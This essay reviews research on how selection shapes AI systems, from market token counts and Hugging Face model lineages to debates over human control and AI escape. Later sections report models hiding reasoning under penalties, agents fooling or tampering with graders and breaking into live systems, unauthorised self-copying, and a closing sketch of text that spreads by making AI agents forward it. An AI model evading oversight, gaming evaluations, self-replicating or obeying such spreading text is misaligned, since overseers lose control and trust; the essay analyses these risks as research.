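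Counting tokens favours systems that use many tokens per task. If model A needs 1,000 tokens per task and model B needs 10,000, and each completes a million tasks, B accounts for 91% of the tokens but half of the completed tasks. A move from short answers to long chains of reasoning could therefore look like a change in which models people prefer. The number of completed tasks and the price of each would be a fairer measure of selection between small specialists and large generalists.

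Price per task can reverse the ranking by price per token. Suppose a small model charges a tenth as much per token as a large one, but uses three times as many tokens and succeeds in only 20% of attempts, while the large one succeeds in 90%. Each attempt by the small model costs 30% as much, but each success costs 35% more. If the small model instead succeeded in 60% of attempts, each success would cost less than half as much as one from the large model. (This assumes that the buyer can recognise failures and try again for free.)

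A programming benchmark isn't enough to predict which coding agent will spread. A developer with a good test suite can give routine fixes to a cheap model and discard the failures automatically. Without such tests, someone has to read every attempt, and paying for their time may cost more than the cheap model saves on tokens.

### Two million models and their descendants

Open models leave a public record of who copied what. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses this record to study inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, by linking each derivative to the model its developer modified. One family tree starts with an IBM language model that has 18 direct descendants: five fine-tuned models and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, and both are fine-tuned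 models.

The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the models' labels and documentation, not their weights. Related models were much more alike than random pairs, which is evidence that variation is heritable, as selection requires. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so developers seem to be changing models in similar directions. Labelling may exaggerate this pattern, because siblings carry a tag naming their shared parent and the parent does not.

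| Trait | Change from parent to fine-tuned or other derivative |
|---|---|
| Task | Different in 23% of cases |
| Licence | Different in 15% of cases, usually less restrictive |
| Languages | From many to one or a few, most often English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and often generated automatically |

The move towards fewer languages is a change between parent and child models, so it belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and isn't evidence of selection for specialists. Selection depends on which models have more descendants, and breadth seems to help there. Laufer and colleagues found that base models with large families tend to support many languages.

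An invented example shows how the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose the site has ten models. Two support ten languages each and eight support one, so the average is 2.8. Each broad model has 20 descendants that support two languages each, and the narrow models have none. The selection term is +7.2 languages, because only the broad models had descendants. The transmission term is −8, because every descendant supports eight fewer languages than its parent. The average falls to 2, even though selection strongly favoured breadth.

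A model's labels can also change more than its abilities. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English conversations may list only English, even though the model can still write French.

The designs that appear most successful depend on whether we count descendants or downloads. FLUX.1-dev, a general image generator, had the most direct descendants, but the most downloaded model was a classifier that detects explicit images. An image classifier is about as close to a functional system as a neural network gets, and many people can use it without anyone wanting to build on it. So a few general lineages can produce most of the descendants while narrow products account for much of the everyday use.

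This mixed outcome differs from a market of independent specialists because many of the derivatives depend on someone else to train the next base model, and a lineage of general models can spread through products that its developer never planned. Developers made the recorded changes and published the results as new models, so the data don't show models learning during use.

### Do architectures evolve like organisms?

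*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares neural network designs with organisms. It collects 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure the effect on performance. Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms chosen for comparison, between 1% and 6% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share in AI to engineers choosing changes that they expect to help.

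That figure depends heavily on how the experiments were found. None of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand showed an improvement, while 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers did. Researchers also tend to publish ablations to show that a component is useful, so harmful removals may be overrepresented. Spiro had only summary statistics for most of the organisms and used them to generate artificial data for comparing the shapes of the distributions.

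Even a perfect match would not show that architectures evolve by selection. Removing parts from ordinary software produces a similar lopsided pattern of effects, and Spiro accepts that this resemblance alone could reflect a general property of modular systems. In addition, "fitness" in the study means benchmark performance, not how widely a design spreads.

The history of architectures is more relevant to breadth. Spiro counted 125 named designs introduced between 2012 and 2024, with peaks in 2017 and 2021. At first they appeared mainly in computer vision, then in language, and later in audio and in systems that combine several kinds of data. Spiro compares this pattern to species filling empty niches after a mass extinction.

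But AI designs move easily between niches. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began in language and later spread to vision, where the study follows its descendants as a separate lineage. A general architecture can therefore enter a niche that specialised designs filled first. Because researchers read each other's papers, similar inventions in different fields are weaker evidence that selection repeatedly produces the same solution. Spiro therefore treats the counts of independent inventions as upper limits.

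### Fashion and subsidy

The peaks in new architectures may partly reflect fashion. When one design succeeds, other developers adopt it, often before any customer has chosen between their old and new versions. For example, ten companies might each sell a legal assistant, two of them built on general models. If the other eight switch to general models and every company keeps its customers, the share built on them rises from 20% to 100% without one product displacing another. Selection may have influenced the developers' expectations, but it did not directly cause this change.

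A neutral control separated the two in the arithmetic market, but nobody can rerun the real AI market without customers. A practical substitute is to follow products that were on sale at the same time and check whether those with a particular trait kept more of their users. Comparing this year's products with last year's would combine the effects of customers' choices and developers' redesigns.

Subsidy is different, because it works through selection. If a general model costs its owner 4 cents per task but sells for 2, and a specialist both costs and sells for 3 cents, buyers who care only about price will choose the general model. The general model has higher fitness for as long as investors cover the loss. When its price rises to 5 cents, the specialist would have the advantage again, if its developer is still in business. A temporary subsidy can therefore permanently affect which lineages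 survive.

Free base models are a subsidy too. When a company pays to train a model and releases the weights, thousands of developers can build specialised versions for a small fraction of the original cost. If companies stopped releasing base models, these developers would have to keep using old ones and would fall behind, as happened with the medical models built on outdated bases. The number of specialised derivatives on Hugging Face therefore reflects a few large companies' willingness to give models away as much as it reflects demand for specialists.

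### Have systems that learn in use gained ground?

Learning during use has spread mainly as a feature added to general models, such as chatbot memories and files of saved skills. People buy the model and the feature together, so sales don't show whether they would pay for the learning alone. None of the market comparisons above isolates it either. When a benchmark sends each question separately, a system can't benefit from earlier ones.

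Cost is one obstacle, as the example of the agent reading its notes suggests. Forgetting is another, at least for systems that change their weights. According to the HIV study, training on a narrow field can weaken general reasoning. MedGemma lost only a little general reasoning ability, but its developers could measure the loss before they released it. An agent that retrains itself at a customer's office might lose an ability that nobody there thinks to check.

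Repeated testing is a third obstacle. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, specialist doctors judged 1,156 pairs of answers, which took roughly 40 hours at the median time of about two minutes per pair. It also required emailing 12,000 doctors. Repeating the comparison every week for one product would be difficult, and repeating it for each hospital whose copy had learned something different would be unrealistic. Feng and colleagues say the cost of collecting new expert ratings already makes it hard to keep such benchmarks up to date.

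Buyers do accept some change without a new test. OpenEvidence had no version number that the researchers could cite, so they could only record the date they used it. But when a provider updates one system for everybody, it can fix a fault that one hospital discovers for all the others too. If every hospital's copy learns separately, each may have its own faults.

Liability could add to the cost, because it may be unclear whether the developer or the hospital is responsible for what a system learned after delivery. A hospital that can't settle this in a contract has a reason to buy the fixed version, even if the one that keeps learning makes fewer mistakes. Insurance or a cap on the developer's liability might change that decision even if the technology didn't improve.

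A direct test would be to sell the same model with and without memory, assign customers to the two versions at random, and compare results and renewals. The price of the version with memory should cover the cost of its extra tokens and checks. The trial should run well past that version's first mistakes and include customers who often repeat the same kinds of work.

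## Does it matter whether humans control which systems are copied?

In the markets for medical, legal and open models, people decided which systems to buy, copy or keep, but they may not always do so. A firm could let its agents order more computing power for themselves, or a program could spread to computers whose owners never agreed to run it. Researchers disagree about how close we are to that, and about how much human control helps in the meantime.

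Müller and colleagues call selection by humans the breeder scenario and selection in an open environment the ecosystem scenario. Mixed cases also exist, because choosing which variants continue is a separate task from copying them. *Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people help with each task, and AI systems can be classified the same way.

| | People choose which variants continue | Nobody chooses |
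|---|---|---|
| People make the copies | A developer tests ten versions and releases the best | An engineer copies whichever agents are still running after a month |
| Systems copy themselves | Agents start new copies, and a company deletes those it doesn't want | A program spreads between computers without permission |

People could therefore lose control of copying and still control selection, as long as they can find the copies they want to delete.

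### Choosing under competition

Hendrycks thinks that human choice offers little protection, because firms and armed forces have to choose whatever keeps them ahead of their rivals. He argues that competition weakens safety measures, which leaves natural selection as a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

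One of his examples compares an agent told never to break the law with an agent told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more. Suppose breaking a rule earns $10,000 and the fine is $200,000. The second agent gains on average by breaking the rule whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5%, but it has to judge that chance well. If it breaks the rule when the chance is really 10%, it loses an average of $10,000 each time, and the first agent does better. A fine of $1 million would lower the threshold to 1%, so a regulator can affect which agents spread without choosing between them.

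Hendrycks expects firms to hand over control gradually. People would check an agent's work carefully at first, stop checking after months without an error, and then replace detailed instructions with broad ones, such as a request to plan a whole marketing campaign. This favours systems that can work autonomously on a broad range of tasks.

It is less clear that selection favours learning after deployment, which Hendrycks does not address in this argument. He imagines AI systems modifying their successors hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At that speed, a lineage of fixed systems could keep up with almost any change in its environment.

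### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that competing AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that this tells us little about what will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that evolve by selection and those that don't. The dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied, whether small changes in design have small effects on fitness, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal Darwinian cases because they copy themselves but have no source of mutations.

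AI development differs from the typical case in at least three ways.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival lineages |
| Source of variation | Blind to what would be useful | Engineers who partly foresee the effects |

Selection between lineages is weaker when they can copy features from each other. If a new feature makes one lineage grow 5% faster per round than another, the ratio between their sizes increases about elevenfold over 50 rounds. If the second lineage copies the feature after two rounds, the ratio increases by only 10%.

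Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, in which people with some foresight select for traits they want. Even ruthless competition can favour docility if the people choosing between the competitors reward it. They also say that deliberate redesign makes evolution less Darwinian, even when a self-improving AI does the redesigning. That description seems right, but redesign by an AI is less reassuring than domestication because the AI could have foresight without sharing human preferences.

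Domestication could favour either functional systems or learners, although Boudry and Friederich do not make this comparison. People keep sheepdogs that go on learning for years, and they keep hens mainly for eggs. Human control makes breeders' preferences decisive. Buyers will select fixed systems if they want behaviour that never changes, or learners if they want an assistant that gets to know the office.

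The breeders also don't have to agree with each other. Müller and colleagues object that many people can copy and modify open models, which looks more like an ecosystem than like farming. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that this is still breeding, even with many breeders. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and their different preferences made the crops diverge. By the same reasoning, many independent AI developers should produce a variety of specialists, and perhaps some learners. Boudry accepts that some breeders will want harmful traits, and compares the result to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive.

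### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading because breeders and AI developers select for different traits. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders have chosen traits that do not affect people's control over an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape their control.

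This would be a correlated response, like the loss of accuracy in the market that charged for tokens. Suppose each extra unit of capability goes with 0.2 units less controllability among the variants a developer considers. If the developer selects only for capability and gains one unit per version, controllability falls by two units over ten versions. The developer can avoid this by selecting for both traits, but will then usually gain capability more slowly.

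Boudry argues against such a correlation by pointing out that developers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and they are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that a functional system can become extremely capable and stay controllable. But a chess engine can only play chess, so it is much weaker evidence about a general agent that can use software and acquire new skills. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has led companies to build better tools for alignment (making AI behave as people intend), and that newer models score better on alignment tests. This is more relevant to general systems, provided that the tests measure the right thing.

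In July 2026, *PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's argument as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who tries 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

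Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a dangerous dog can harm only the people near it, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy. Neither side mentions that the problem is worse for learners, because tests before release become a poorer guide to a copy's behaviour as it goes on learning. People who choose which AI systems to copy, and who worry about rare failures, therefore have a reason to prefer fixed systems, or at least to limit what a system can learn.

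### Selection for performance or for survival

Boudry also uses Drexler's argument that machine learning does not select whole systems that have to survive. Developers adjust parameters, compare architectures and training methods, and keep whatever improves performance. A translation model that resisted being switched off would not translate any better, so this process would not favour that resistance. Natural selection does favour self-preservation, because a wild animal that made no effort to stay alive would leave few offspring.

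On this basis, Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which include a deep drive to preserve themselves, from the narrow targets people set for software. He argues that a language model that appears to deceive someone has nothing to gain, because whether the deception succeeds does not affect whether the model is copied in future.

That last claim is too strong. If users give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, and its developer uses those ratings to train the next version, flattery will spread even if the chatbot has no interests of its own. Selection only requires that more flattering systems be copied more often, which the Price equation expresses as a covariance. A similar point holds for deceiving evaluators in Harris's model. Drexler's argument gives us good reason not to assume that AI systems have a survival instinct, but selection for performance can still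 favour behaviour that merely looks like good performance.

Drexler adds that developers increasingly build compound systems, in which dozens of specialised models may start up for a short task and then stop, with no lasting entity coordinating them. This suggests that if developers replace each component when a better one appears, selection among functional systems acts on the components and favours those that do a bounded job well. Drexler does not spell this out in the passages Boudry quotes. A component that stops after each task can't accumulate lessons itself, so any lasting learning has to be in a shared store of notes, which could persist for years while the models that use it are replaced.

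### When AI systems depend on human help

Even without direct control over copying, people might influence selection by helping the systems that help them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility. Its basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses all its resources to replicate, which the paper calls self-directed behaviour, or devotes a fraction c of them to a service for humans, which it calls aligned behaviour. Each lineage has an inherited trait f, the share of its instances that show aligned behaviour.

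Helping humanity as a whole does not give a lineage an advantage, because rival lineages share the benefits. To gain an advantage, the lineage needs some reward that its rivals don't get. In the model, each cycle has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance in a lineage at once, such as a failure of their shared weights or infrastructure. After a shock, people restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Each restored instance adds h_H offspring. The lineage can also recover by itself, which gives every instance h_A offspring.

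If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above one half, selection favours an aligned share of

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second reflects help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the third reflects the lineage's ability to recover without them. Here are the results when shocks occur in 2% of cycles and alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources.

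| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-recovery | Self-recovery at 10% of human help | Self-recovery at 20% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top-left cell, a lineage that never helps humans dies out at the first shock. A lineage with an aligned share of 20% gives up only 2% of its growth in normal cycles and gets some of its members restored. This is bet-hedging again, and it works only if the instances of a lineage do not all behave the same way.

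Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. If people reward each instance they judge to be aligned with at least 11% of its normal output, and their judgments are correct 95% of the time, selection favours full alignment. The reward then makes up for what an instance loses by helping, and restoration after a shock is an additional benefit.

### How long the incentive lasts

Lo and Zhao find several ways alignment can lose its advantage even when selection favours it at first. For example, a lineage can invest in its own recovery. With 95% accuracy, a 10% cost and h_H equal to 1, investment becomes the better choice once each unit of resources produces more than nine units of recovery, and the aligned share then drops straight to zero. Below that threshold, selection favours helping humans and not investing.

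Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If total human help is limited, each instance gets less of it as the number of instances grows, while its ability to recover by itself stays the same.

People may also stop directing their help carefully. Judging AI behaviour takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from alignment, those who make no effort do better than those who do. Lo and Zhao show that selection then eliminates the careful humans. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can take over the population, but only if there are enough of them to begin with. (Selection among humans takes many generations, although people could change their habits much faster.)

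Humans may also die out even if some AI activity is aligned. If aligned and self-directed activity have equal and opposite effects on human population growth, and these effects increase without limit as AI becomes more abundant, at least half of all AI activity must be aligned for humans to survive. That is far more than any share in the table. If AI lineages can also outgrow humans without human help, the human population declines to zero. A lineage that can't recover by itself is less dangerous because, as people become fewer, they restore fewer instances, and the AI population shrinks before it can eliminate them.

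The outcome can depend on luck. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, 52% reached the level of alignment humans needed within ten human generations. A larger human population could give more help, so early population growth encouraged alignment and early decline discouraged it.

These predictions about human survival are much less secure than the result about insurance, because Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed activity harms humans. A self-directed system might have no effect on humans, or might benefit them by accident.

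The model doesn't include breadth or learning in use, but it suggests that functional systems and open-ended learners would differ. A functional system such as an invoice reader can't rent a server or repair its own software, so it depends on people after any failure. An agent that keeps acquiring skills could learn to do both. Open-ended learners' incentive to help humans would therefore probably weaken first, and being able to recover by themselves would give them an advantage over functional systems.

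### Why stronger penalties can fail

People can also control reproduction directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that such penalties must be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but that very strong penalties can favour evasion when evaluation is imperfect.

Suppose, for example, that if nobody interfered, a self-directed system would leave 100 copies, an aligned system would leave 90, and a system that spends resources on reliably passing every evaluation would leave 85. Evaluators judge the first two types correctly 90% of the time, and each system they judge to be self-directed loses a fraction of its copies.

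| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| 30% of copies | 73 | 87 | 85 |
| 80% of copies | 28 | 83 | 85 |

Aligned systems do best when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, the evaluators' mistakes harm aligned systems so much that evasion is the better strategy. If the evaluators were right 99% of the time, even a 100% penalty would favour alignment over evasion. Systems with a bounded task and fixed behaviour are easier to evaluate accurately, so strict control should work better on functional systems than on learners.

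Evaluators have already run into this difficulty. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and co-authors, in which penalising models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning led them to conceal it. They also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face's live systems. Neither case involved competition over many generations, but both show that AI systems can score well without behaving as intended.

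The strongest penalty a developer can impose on a model in the market is to refuse to release it. Suppose a company cancels the release of its most capable model because the model went beyond its authorised scope in internal tests. This would fit Boudry's claim that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive and select against that behaviour in later releases. It would also be evidence against the view that competition always forces firms to release their most capable systems.

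However, the company could act only on a fault that its tests detected, and a model with a better-hidden fault might pass. Shelving a release also may not end its lineage, because a developer can reuse the weights or training methods in the next model. An invoice reader's authorised scope is easier to define and enforce than a general agent's, so a developer should seldom have to cancel a functional system for this reason.

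Control also has to last. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment that people establish through restrictions gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

### What selection without humans would require

For selection to continue without human control, AI systems would have to copy themselves, obtain computing power and electricity, and survive attempts to remove them. Their copies would also have to vary in ways that later copies inherit.

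In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues say that current AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instruction, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry thinks that scenario is still some way off, because people have controlled AI's reproduction throughout its history. He points out that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which agents had offspring depended largely on benchmarks chosen by humans.

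They also differ over how much weight to give the worst case. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

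*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. One could be the share of copies that an operator can locate and delete within a day, and another could be the number of generations a lineage has gone through without a person approving a copy. The second matters because an escaped program starts with the traits its developers gave it, and selection needs time to change them.

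### Small replicators and costly learners

If humans don't control which systems are copied, selection might not favour intelligence. Müller and colleagues point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself, and that cheating and parasitism evolve even in very simple digital systems. A small program with fixed behaviour could therefore spread faster than a sophisticated learner.

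Size alone makes a large difference to how quickly a system can be copied. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes, while copying a 10-megabyte program takes less than a second. The model also needs a powerful computer, whose owner is more likely to notice that something else is using it.

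A learner has an advantage when defenders block its old ways of spreading, because it can find new ones. Suppose a small replicator doubles every day, but each new defence destroys 99.9% of its copies, leaving only resistant variants. A learner grows by 20% a day, but adapts so quickly that the defences never affect it. If a new defence arrives every ten days, the small replicator barely grows over time and the learner overtakes it. If defences arrive every 20 days, the small replicator stays ahead. The two grow equally fast in the long run if defences arrive about every 13.5 days.

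This calculation makes favourable assumptions about both: that resistant variants always exist, which may not be true of a population of exact copies, and that no defence ever works against the learner. But it shows that whether the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks here depends on how often the defenders change their methods. The small replicator would do better if new defences took months to arrive, and the learner would do better if they improved constantly.

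Boudry expects people to use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down those that have escaped. He notes that computer viruses and the people who fight them have adapted to each other for decades without a true catastrophe. That record may not apply to AI systems, because past viruses could not invent new methods of attack by themselves. Better defenders could also change the escaped systems they are fighting. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistance in bacteria.

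A learner could reduce its size by using a model that runs on someone else's computers. Its own code might then be only a few megabytes, and it could store what it learned in a file. But the model's provider could cut off access, so people would again have some control over which copies survived.

The smallest replicators might depend on learners instead of replacing them. A few lines of text could spread by causing every AI agent that reads them to send them on. The text would need no weights and almost no storage, since the agents would supply the computing power. It could multiply much faster than the agents do, but it would have to change whenever they learned to ignore it.
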